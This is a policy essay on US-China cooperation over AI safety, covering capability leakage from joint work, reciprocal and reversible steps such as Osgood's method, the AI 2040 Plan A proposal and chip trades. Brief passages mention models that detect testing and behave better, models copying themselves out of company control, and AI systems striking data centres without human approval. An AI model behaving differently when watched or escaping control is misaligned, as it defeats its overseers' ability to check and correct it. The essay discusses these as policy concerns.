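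A joint AI safety project could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities and so give everyone more capable, perhaps more dangerous, models. It could also help the rival more than the leader. This is a separate risk because a leader may accept progress that both countries share and still refuse to let the gap close. The project might expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, two countries estimating how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to their digital infrastructure would have to describe that infrastructure to each other. Finally, a partner could use the project for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

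They then assessed four areas of work for these risks. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes computing clusters and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Enables sabotage | Judgement |
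|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal new properties of a model | Avoidable if the checks cover only what both sides already know | Possible: chip designs, data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | No, if they record established practice | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out security detail | No direct access to systems, but states can bend standards to their advantage | Less challenging |
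| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools serve any research | Possible, though partners can see how others use a shared system | Possible where it builds on national systems | Serious: misuse of computing power, backdoors | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly, when developers chase a high score | Serious where testers share ways to bring out a skill | Depends on the subject: yes for cyberattack, no for false or biased content | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint testing of models | More challenging |

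Bucknall and colleagues judge verification favourably partly because confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, does not make any model more capable. Engineers who design checks together could still learn a lot about each other's chips. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They also suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, which would make it harder for either country to hide them.

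Evaluations are harder to separate from capability sharing, mainly because of elicitation. Testers look for instructions and tools that bring out the most a model can do. Researchers found some years ago that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since made this testing technique part of their products by building the phrase into their reasoning models' standing instructions. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can also use a good test to measure progress towards it.

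All these ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much a rival gains from any project, and they left the benefits of cooperation for later work, so a low rating means only that an area looks less risky. Some of them work for organisations that promote dialogue with China, such as the Safe AI Forum, but their reasons can be checked independently and do not all favour cooperation. The bigger weakness is that each area covers very different projects. Evaluation tools, for example, include both *Inspect*, the British government's software for testing models, which is already public and would reveal almost nothing if shared, and new cyberattack tests, which could reveal a great deal.

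RAND also prefers nontechnical topics and gives several examples. The two countries could compare their frameworks for managing risk, since the US standards agency and a Chinese industry alliance each have one. They could discuss "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm, or what each has learned about running a safety institute. RAND thinks the United States might gain more than it gives in such exchanges. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how such reporting should work. An administration would find such an exchange easy to defend because it could tell Congress what the United States had gained.

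### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years quantifies how much capability leaks from joint safety work. The best evidence is what researchers in both countries say they would share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called some research on assessing dangerous capabilities an "area of mutual interest". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that rivals can often agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn at "little to no competitive cost". It lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba.

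These people know what their employers guard most closely, so their view deserves some weight. But the document makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which would cover many of the methods that worry opponents. It also gives opponents another argument. Casper and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), and they call progress on those problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". If that is right, helping a country make AI more reliable also helps it use AI across its economy.

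Separation looks hardest in software security. Casper and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, gives finding such flaws as an example of a dual-use capability, because a defender patches the flaw that an attacker would exploit. Two governments could agree to use this capability only for defence, but sharing it would also give the other side the means to attack.

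Some safety techniques take capability away. Developers can filter material about weapons out of the data before they train a model, and Casper and colleagues consider this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Researchers are also trying to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, which requires no change to a model. Sharing any of these methods could still reveal something useful to a weapons designer, such as a precise list of what to filter, but adopting them would not make a rival's models more capable.

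### When 25 percent safer is not worth 2 percent more capable

Sheehan's hypothetical technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If an adversary adopts it, the trade-off is not always good, although it looks clearly favorable. Some numbers, also hypothetical, help illustrate when the trade-off would be bad.

Suppose 25 percent safer means that each use of the model is a quarter less likely to cause a serious accident. If people then use the model a third more, the number of accidents returns to where it started (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1), and any further growth in use causes more accidents than before. RAND compares this to a driver who may go faster with better seatbelts and brakes. American officials similarly worried that better locks on its nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. If unreliability is what keeps AI out of power stations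 and military command posts, use of a safer model could easily grow by more than a third, and the model would spread to places where an accident does the most damage.

This objection is weaker for dangers that hardly depend on how many people use a model. A terrorist needs only one copy of a model that can help make a pathogen, so doubling the number of ordinary customers adds little danger, and most of the 25 percent improvement remains. Americans also have a direct interest in the safeguards on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, because these models are only months behind the frontier and nobody can recall them after release.

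How much the 2 percent narrows the American lead depends on who already has the technique. If it is new to both countries and both adopt it, the gap between them stays about the same. If American laboratories already use it, only the Chinese ones gain. In that case, if models improve by 4 percent a month on the scale in question, sharing the technique would shorten a three-month lead by about two weeks, or a sixth. Sharing five such techniques would shorten it by about two and a half months, though if their safety effects multiplied, they would also cut the accident rate by about three quarters.

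Whether to accept that trade depends on what the lead would bring. RAND argues that keeping methods secret for even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up, though it grants some truth to the argument that secrecy only delays Chinese researchers, who will eventually find most of the same methods themselves. Someone who expects whichever country first reaches a certain level of AI to gain a lasting advantage should refuse the five gifts. The case for accepting them is much stronger if the lead mostly means a few months of extra sales.

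A 2 percent gain is also an average, which could reflect slightly better answers to everything or a large improvement in finding software flaws. A leading state should refuse the second kind of gain even if the safety benefit is real. Officials would also struggle to establish the 25 percent figure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* observes that safety is harder to measure than capability, and Casper and colleagues warn that some models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave better during the test. A congressional committee could therefore check what the rival gained much more easily than what the world gained in safety.

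Sheehan reasonably answers some of this by arguing that the American lead in testing and safeguards is "far from guaranteed" and that a future advance might come from China, in which case the United States would benefit from sharing. Sheehan also wants officials to watch the balance between safety and capability closely. That is sensible, but someone would have to judge each technique before anyone describes it to the other side.

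### How Bessent presents the talks

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far in a speech, mostly about trade, at the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, adds that each country would use the incident channel to warn promptly of serious incidents involving its own models.

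Bessent combined a safety-only framing with a promise to keep competing. He told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and, as The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* (2026) noted, made no commitment to limit the pace of development. He had been stressing the competition for months. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) quoted him as saying that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk at all. He said then that the cooperation was meant to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models, which made criminals and terrorists its target. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the headline of *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In September,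 *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race.

The incident channel and human control are protocols in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and Bessent can fairly call them safety only. That label is more doubtful for exchanges of testing practices, because it depends on how much detail officials share. American officials might explain which dangers they test for and what result would delay a release. But if they also explained how their testers got a model to break into a network, they would be sharing capabilities, even if the agenda called it safety work. Neither The Straits Times nor Newsroom America mentions a rule for telling the two apart, and an opponent of the speech would probably attack that gap first.

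Chinese state media reported a milder version of the speech. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote for Xinhua that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. They said nothing about testing models or about illusions, and gave more space to friendship and shared prosperity. The omission could be ordinary editing, but Chinese readers would not learn from the article that the United States expects an exchange on testing.

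Trump's remarks fit the framing less well. The Yeshiva World reported that in a CBS interview released two days before the speech, Trump did not object to guardrails as such but did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with Sheehan's account of Chinese rules that require companies to register and test their models. As a modest benefit, the talks might show each government what the other already requires of its companies.

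### What "safety" means in Beijing

A more basic objection from China hawks is that the two governments may mean different things by safety. Jay Kimmel (2026), a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, set out their case in the newsletter ChinaTalk. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and for preventing "malicious use". An American might take this to mean that a model should obey its operators and refuse to help criminals. Chinese officials can also mean protecting their country's technology industry and national security from foreign threats.

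History supports the hawks' concern. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In 2014, Chinese regulators told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" technology, which American companies took as an order to replace foreign products with Chinese ones. Regulators suspended the rule the next year after the companies protested. On AI, a government that counts political dissent as a security threat could sincerely describe a censorship tool as a safety measure. Training from human feedback would help it build such a tool, so a joint programme to make models "controllable" could help it censor, as American critics fear.

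There is suspicion in China too. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article claiming that the United States has conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead help him with an American audience, but they make that claim more plausible in China.

Kimmel accepts most of the hawks' points but denies that they make cooperation on safety hopeless. The two governments will never agree about censorship, Kimmel argues, and Washington should respond to it at home and by spreading American AI abroad. To identify the dangers that both governments want to avoid, Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for dialogue by value and feasibility. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six were involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. The topics with the highest combined scores were chemical, biological and nuclear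 threats from AI models, biosecurity controls, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk. The former officials were much more pessimistic than the others and gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The sample is tiny and drawn from one diplomat's contacts, but the former officials' doubts are worth taking seriously because they have taken part in such talks.

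The best reply to the hawks is to avoid disputed terms such as "safety". In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to accept the other's idea of safety. An agreement on AI could likewise name the events it covers, such as a model giving working instructions for a nerve agent or copying itself out of a company's control. Chinese researchers seem able to work at this level of detail. Contributors from Huawei, Alibaba and a Chinese government think tank put their names to the 2026 Singapore document, which lists specific dangers from pathogens, cyberattacks and models that resist oversight. They were not speaking for Xi, though, and while precise wording would keep the United States from accidentally helping China with censorship, it would not stop China from using other AI tools for it.

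### Joint work that is honestly safety only

A project counts as purely safety work if it shares no capabilities. Incident warnings qualify if they cover what happened and how to contain it but leave out how the model acquired the skill involved. A common definition of an incident, agreed red lines, comparisons of each country's AI regulations, and screening of DNA orders also qualify. Much verification research does too, particularly research on confirming facts that both sides already know, unless it requires engineers to reveal their chip designs.

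Even these projects could make China somewhat stronger. RAND admits that some nontechnical advice could lead Chinese organisations to use AI more by making them more confident about it. So an official can truthfully say that the work transfers no capability, but should not promise that China won't benefit.

Tests of dangerous skills are especially hard to share because the subjects on which American and Chinese interests align most closely are also the most secret. Both governments want to keep terrorists from using an AI model to make a pathogen, but the questions that would reveal whether a model can help are sensitive. Officials can still say which dangers they test for, when they test and what they do about a bad result. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments, which keep the test data private. If these work well enough, one country could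 test the other's model without revealing the questions.

Unpublished training methods, techniques for bringing out a model's hidden skills, new interpretability results and shared computing clusters do not qualify. A government may still decide, on Sheehan's reasoning, that the safety gained by sharing some of them outweighs the capability China gains. It should then acknowledge that China will gain some capability. If it promises that nothing of value will reach China and investigators later find one useful technique, as they did with Loral's advice on rockets, supporters of the incident channel will have to defend that promise as well as the channel.

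## Reciprocal and reversible steps

Even if an administration cannot promise that China will gain nothing, it can promise to stop as soon as China fails to do its part. A reciprocal step is a limited concession that one side continues only if the other matches it. A reversible step is a concession that a government can later withdraw, leaving the rival with no lasting gain. A step can be one without being the other. For example, two governments that publish their training methods on the same day have acted reciprocally, but neither can take back the information.

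### Osgood's method

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of this approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw the arms race as a spiral of threats and wanted to reverse it through "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction" (GRIT). One government publicly announces a small conciliatory act, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the rival to respond in some way. It then carries out the act without waiting for negotiations. If the rival responds, the next act can be somewhat riskier. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists Osgood's other rules, which include varying the kind of act and keeping each one secret until it is announced.

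The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) recommends steps that are small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large enough to convince an adversary that something has changed. Steps that meet both conditions are hard to find. A friendly speech, for example, rarely convinces anyone because a government loses nothing by withdrawing it.

Osgood also wanted a government to keep going for a considerable time even if the rival did not respond at once, or if tensions rose elsewhere. That would be difficult in Washington, where a president who kept making unanswered concessions would soon have to explain them to Congress. Osgood later became more cautious. By 1980 he had ten criteria, with much more emphasis on protecting a government whose partner defects (Bidgood, 2020). The temptation to cheat also grows with the stakes, and Bidgood cites a warning from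 another scholar, Wheeler, that the method does not ensure that a partner who keeps small promises will keep large ones.

### Kennedy in 1963 and Bush in 1991

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. A hotline and a partial test ban followed that summer. The Belfer Center also lists later reciprocal cuts in the production of bomb material, in defence budgets and in troops in Central Europe.

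It is less clear that Kennedy was using Osgood's method. The Belfer Center states that he knew the book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT himself and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, sent by a Harvey Sanford of Ann Arbor, but this shows only that a copy arrived. The United States also gave up little by pausing, because it had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, and both leaders had been badly frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. So the episode is decent evidence that a public, conditional pause can draw a response, but weak evidence for a planned sequence of steps.

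An earlier pause in nuclear testing had gone worse. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of explosions it had evidently been preparing. The United States tested underground within weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a full atmospheric series. Either government could end the pause at any time, but the Soviet Union gained several months by preparing to do so.

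The 1963 exchange had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approach of an election year in which the administration did not want more accommodation. He also thought the policy had worked too well, because Moscow began making its own offers and Washington had to match them or take the blame for spoiling the mood. A president who invites reciprocity therefore gives the rival some influence over the American agenda, which opponents at home can reasonably dislike.

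The withdrawals of 1991 were much larger. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. START, the treaty on long-range weapons which the two men had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. Stanford researchers had been studying such exchanges, which they called "reciprocal unilateral measures," since 1990. They explain in a report from the Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) that detailed treaties looked too slow when both countries could cut quickly but still needed to coordinate.

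Bush did not need a Senate vote, and many of the weapons had lost their purpose once Germany was united. He also had an urgent reason to act, because thousands of Soviet warheads were in republics that were about to become independent.

To move this fast, both governments gave up the ability to inspect what the other had done. New Paradigms Forum's *Countervailing Posture, the “Offensive Nuclear Umbrella,” and the Future of Arms Control*, a speech by a critic of Russia's record, accuses Moscow of refusing to comply. Russia has denied such charges, and the 1991 announcements include no procedure for settling the dispute. In 2000 George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, proposed cutting long-range weapons the same way because negotiations took too long. Carnegie Endowment (2000) questioned whether unilateral promises would be enough for the weapons that threaten American territory most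 directly.

### North Korea and the late deliveries

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a written schedule of reciprocal steps between the United States and North Korea. North Korea froze its small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger ones and let international inspectors watch the site. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and agreed to arrange the construction of two modern reactors, with a target date of 2003. North Korea was to account fully for its past nuclear work before it received the key reactor parts, and to dismantle its old reactors at the end of the schedule.

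President Clinton made the deal without submitting it to the Senate. Eighteen days later, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and many of them regarded the agreement as a reward for blackmail. Congress hindered it without repealing it, providing the oil money late, in smaller amounts than the programme needed and with more and more conditions, so tankers arrived behind schedule. The reactors also fell years behind, though Congress was not the main cause. South Korea and Japan were paying for most of the work, and a North Korean submarine landing in 1996 and a missile launch over Japan in 1998 delayed it. Workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002.

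By then North Korea had been secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2003 it restarted the reactor and extracted plutonium from fuel rods that had been in storage since the freeze.

Critics of the agreement conclude that North Korea took the oil and cheated. Defenders reply that Washington fell behind on its commitments first and that the freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years. Both arguments have merit. The late oil deliveries gave North Korea a grievance and weakened the American claim to have kept its side, though they do not excuse a secret enrichment programme. The freeze looked reversible under the agreement's terms but turned out to be partly permanent, because the two unfinished reactors decayed so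 badly while it lasted that North Korea never completed them.

Clinton's negotiators had promised regular deliveries that depended on annual votes by legislators who had never agreed to the plan. This design flaw would have caused trouble even with an honest partner. A reciprocal step on AI would be vulnerable in the same way if it needed new money every year, but not if officials could take it under existing powers.

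### What ten small steps are worth

A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why governments split a large bargain into pieces. Suppose full cooperation with a rival is worth 60 to the leading country and being cheated is worth −100. If the country thinks there is an even chance that the rival is reliable, accepting the whole bargain at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so it should refuse.

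Now suppose the country divides the bargain into ten equal steps and stops the first time the rival cheats. In each step, it gains 6 if the rival cooperates and loses 10 if the rival cheats. A reliable rival completes all ten, for a gain of 60. An unreliable one cheats at once, for a loss of 10. The plan is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 10 = +25. The first step on its own loses 2 on average, but the country learns from it whether the rival is reliable.

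That result depends on the unreliable rival cheating early. A cleverer rival would behave well for nine steps and cheat on the tenth. If the steps are equal, this does little harm, because the nine honest steps gain 54 and the last loses only 10. But Osgood's steps grow as confidence grows. If the last step contains 90 percent of the stakes, a rival who waits for it causes a net loss of 84, and the plan is worth −12. Good behaviour on the small steps would also reveal nothing about the rival's reliability, since reliable and unreliable rivals would act alike.

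Slow detection similarly reduces the plan's value. If the country discovers the cheating only after *k* steps, the plan is worth 30 − 5*k*, which falls to zero at *k* = 6. With a step every two months, cheating that goes unnoticed for a year would wipe out the whole advantage.

The damage from sharing knowledge may not divide into tenths, because the first method a laboratory shares might let the rival work out most of the rest alone. If that one disclosure does 80 in damage instead of 10, the plan is worth −10, even if the country stops immediately. A country that could completely undo a step would lose nothing if the rival cheated. Even the single leap would then be worth 30, so a government that can take back what it gave has less need to go slowly.

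Theories of bargaining often leave out a risk from domestic politics, which is that each new step gives opponents another chance to attack the plan. If every step has a 95 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive is about 60 percent. The expected value of the plan falls from 25 to about 18, assuming that completed steps keep their value if the series ends early.

| Plan | Expected value |
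|---|---|
| One leap | −20 |
| Ten equal steps, rival cheats at the first | +25 |
| Ten equal steps, rival cheats only at the last | +52 |
| Last step holds 90 percent of the stakes, rival cheats there | −12 |
| Cheating found only after six equal steps | 0 |
| First disclosure costs 80 | −10 |
| Ten equal steps, each with a 95 percent chance of surviving at home | +18 |

Small steps are therefore most useful with a partner one distrusts. If the rival were 90 percent likely to be reliable, and a large vote were as easy to win as a small one, the leap would be worth about 42 and the ten steps about 40. In practice a large vote is harder to win, especially in the Senate, and political failures cluster after elections and scandals. An administration could limit its exposure by asking Congress to approve the whole series once, with an automatic stop if the other side cheats. At the same 95 percent,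 that version is worth about 24.

### Which AI concessions a government can take back

The calculation treats all concessions alike, but those on offer in AI differ greatly in how much a rival would keep after a breakdown.

| Concession | How to withdraw it | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Cancel the next one | Whatever its officials learned in the room |
| Access to a model over the internet | Close the accounts | The model's answers, which can help train another model |
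| Rented computing power | Cut off the service | Models already trained on it |
| Chips sold outright | Stop further sales and support | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |
| Published methods | Impossible | Everything, as does everyone else |
| Know-how passed between engineers | End further contact | The skill, which its engineers can teach to others |

Access to a model belongs near the top of the table only if the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Once the developer gives a rival the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot get them back. Even with hosted access, a competitor can collect the model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, a method known as distillation.

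Chip sales are partly reversible. A government can't recall chips it has sold, but they age quickly, and each new generation makes them less valuable. Renting is much easier to reverse. An American company could let Chinese customers use chips in a data centre in a third country and end the arrangement in an afternoon. The customers would lose the computing power but keep any model they had already trained and copied out, so the length of each rental matters as well as its size.

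Opponents have the most reason to fear the steps in the bottom two rows. A suspension clause can't protect the United States in those cases, so an administration shouldn't describe sharing methods or know-how as reversible, even if the first instalment is small. The Loral review was short and ended completely, but critics still worried years later about what Chinese engineers had learned from it.

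### The hostage data centres of Plan A

The most elaborate attempt to make AI cooperation reversible is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, until 2040. The United States and China would agree around the end of this decade to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and improve themselves ever faster. The two countries would monitor each other's chips and publish their research methods. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo presents the plan as a recommendation, and the group puts the odds of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

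Reversibility is one of the plan's four principles because companies would keep building data centres under the deal while holding back the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed after several years, they could resume the race with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built since the signing to be destroyed if the deal breaks down, which would return both countries roughly to where they started.

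The plan has two ways to make each country's new computing power depend on the other's cooperation. In the first, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either country stopped sending codes, the other's chips would shut down. The second method is physical. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia, within China's reach, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If relations broke down, each owner would destroy its own equipment before the rival could seize it. The group calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

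*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, explains the odd locations of the sites. An owner might try to defend a distant site, which could lead to a battle, or the rival might decide that attacking it was too costly and leave it standing. A site that the owner obviously cannot hold is more likely to be destroyed, with less risk of bombing. Each country would also keep an agreed stock of chips in storage, in proportions that reflect the balance before the deal, so that it could return to using them if the sites were destroyed.

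In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson supports the general aim but doubts that the destruction would happen. Total computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project had estimated that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so Davidson calculates that an explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess of six times faster for each tenfold increase, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Across that range, the explosion in 2033 would take between about six days and a month, which would still give two governments little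 time to detect cheating and agree on what it means.

Davidson's strongest objection is that a cheated country would have little reason to enforce the deal. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage it from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between both countries losing their new data centres and neither losing them. Destroying them would wreck much of China's own economy without restoring its position. In Plan A, by Davidson's account, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 percent, but the stored chips follow the old split of 80 to 8. By enforcing the deal, China would fall from more than half the American level to a tenth of it. A country that has caught up will therefore be less willing to enforce the deal the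 more closely doing so restores the starting position.

Kokotajlo answers that the cost should be huge, because nobody should destroy an economy over a tariff. A country would do it only to stop something worse, and would settle other disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that a new American president might call the others' bluff and race ahead, but argues that the world would still have had several calmer years to study the danger. That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it abandons much of the claim that the agreement is reversible.

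One of Davidson's possible fixes is to let reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This looks politically hopeless, given the understanding Bessent described in November that humans should always be involved in such decisions.

Other critics worry that someone would use the mechanism too readily. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on chips than its rival might also start the destruction to gain an advantage. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, compares the data centres to hostages. Their owners might feel pressed to use them before losing them, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. A member of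 the Plan A team replied to *Is it Actually a Deal?* that the arrangement would still improve on the present situation, and invited proposals for better rules.

Publishing research, as the plan proposes, is harder to defend as reversible. Kokotajlo says "you can't really uninvent algorithms," which is his main reason for letting the chip supply grow while holding software back. Davidson would instead ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly, so that less computing power is available when the deal fails. He adds that governments could later move from that version to Plan A much more easily than they could tear down an industry. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. But under Plan A as written, China would keep everything American companies had published, so if the deal broke down, the United States would regain its lead in chips but not in methods. Friedman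 expects Washington to reject the plan for this reason, since Congress would be least willing to give China the very access that would attract it to the deal.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent that an AI deal with a rival state would collapse or seriously decline within ten years. That is roughly 7 percent a year, slightly higher than the 5 percent per step in the worked example. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions two historical extremes, the START treaties with Moscow, which held for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which held for barely two years.

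Kokotajlo has since suggested a start closer to Osgood's approach. The United States would regulate its own companies first, then seek a deal if China raced ahead recklessly. One rule might require companies to use about 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. He guesses, without having studied it closely, that this might slow American progress by a quarter or a half. He thinks it would slow China too, because Chinese laboratories copy so much from American ones. Congress could repeal such a rule the following year, and China would have received no chips or secrets in the meantime. Opponents would object that the lost months are a concession too. A reader commenting on Plan A on the AI Futures Project's website similarly said that slowing America down could be a goal in itself for China.

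### An agreement that Congress narrowed

The US-China Science and Technology Agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979, acquired safeguards under political pressure. It gives government agencies and scientists a framework for working together but provides little funding of its own. The two governments renewed it for decades, usually for five years at a time and with little public argument. Supporters credit it with joint work on influenza and air pollution, and with a large trial in China that showed folic acid prevents serious birth defects.

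In June 2023, ten House Republicans led by Mike Gallagher asked the State Department to let the US-China Science and Technology Agreement expire. They argued that China had used joint research to strengthen its military. A Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States a few months earlier, and they pointed to a 2018 project in which American government scientists had worked with China on weather balloons. The Biden administration extended the agreement for six months, and then for six more, while it negotiated changes. The agreement lapsed in August 2024.

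The United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement on 13 December 2024 for five years, counted from the date it lapsed. The new version covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also has stronger terms on researcher safety and data sharing, and a procedure for resolving disputes. Republicans still complained that the Biden administration had rushed it through weeks before Trump took office.

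This history supports part of the case for reversible steps. The fixed term forced officials to defend the agreement regularly, and the approaching deadline gave American negotiators leverage because they were willing to let the agreement lapse. However, the deadline also gave opponents a date to organise around, as the 95 percent calculation would predict. The renewed agreement left out the fields that worried Congress most, so its renewal is weak evidence of whether similar safeguards could protect cooperation on frontier AI. Stricter rules on data and disputes might satisfy a critic who thinks earlier exchanges were one-sided, but they will not satisfy one who thinks the subject itself is too dangerous.

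### Trading safety steps for chips

Of the concessions the United States could make, China has the most obvious reason to want looser export controls on chips. Advocates of a trade argue that if Washington wants China to accept burdensome limits on its own companies, it has to offer something in return, and that appeals to shared danger may not be enough. Friedman includes "conditional export-control relief" among the measures that could be worthwhile, alongside notifications, hotlines and limited inspections, with concessions that either country can withdraw. America's long lead in chips would also help the offer keep its value.

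The two governments have already bargained over chips, though not for safety. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit earlier export limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so a concession that Washington considers generous may bring little in return.

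Sheehan opposes making safety part of such a bargain. A government that tests its models only to obtain chips will do the work half-heartedly, and AI safety needs sustained effort because the problems keep changing. Sheehan prefers what he calls "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two compare notes. Neither country's work depends on a concession from the other, so neither loses much if the other cheats. American officials could still learn whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger by asking detailed questions, which people who have done the work can usually answer.

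Two further arguments support Sheehan's position. Because safety is so hard to measure, the United States would be trading chips for something it could not easily check. An administration that sold chips in exchange for testing reports also could no longer defend the dialogue to Congress as limited to safety, because the chips would add to the rival's AI capability.

Supporters of a trade can reply that governments acting in parallel will do only what serves their national interest. The Chinese government will run any test it considers useful, even without a trade, but it has no such reason to let foreigners into its data centres or to hold back a model that might overtake the American ones. Sheehan admits that the modest approach may not be enough if the technology advances in a dangerous direction.

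Sheehan has the better case on the incident channel and the exchange of testing practices now under discussion, because both countries should want these without getting something else in return. But China would expect compensation for a binding limit on development, since it would be giving up a chance to catch up. If an administration ever made that trade, renting China computing power for short periods would be safer than selling it, with each renewal depending on something inspectors could count. The administration would first have to lift the Commerce Department's November limits on such rentals.

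## Verification before anything is transferred

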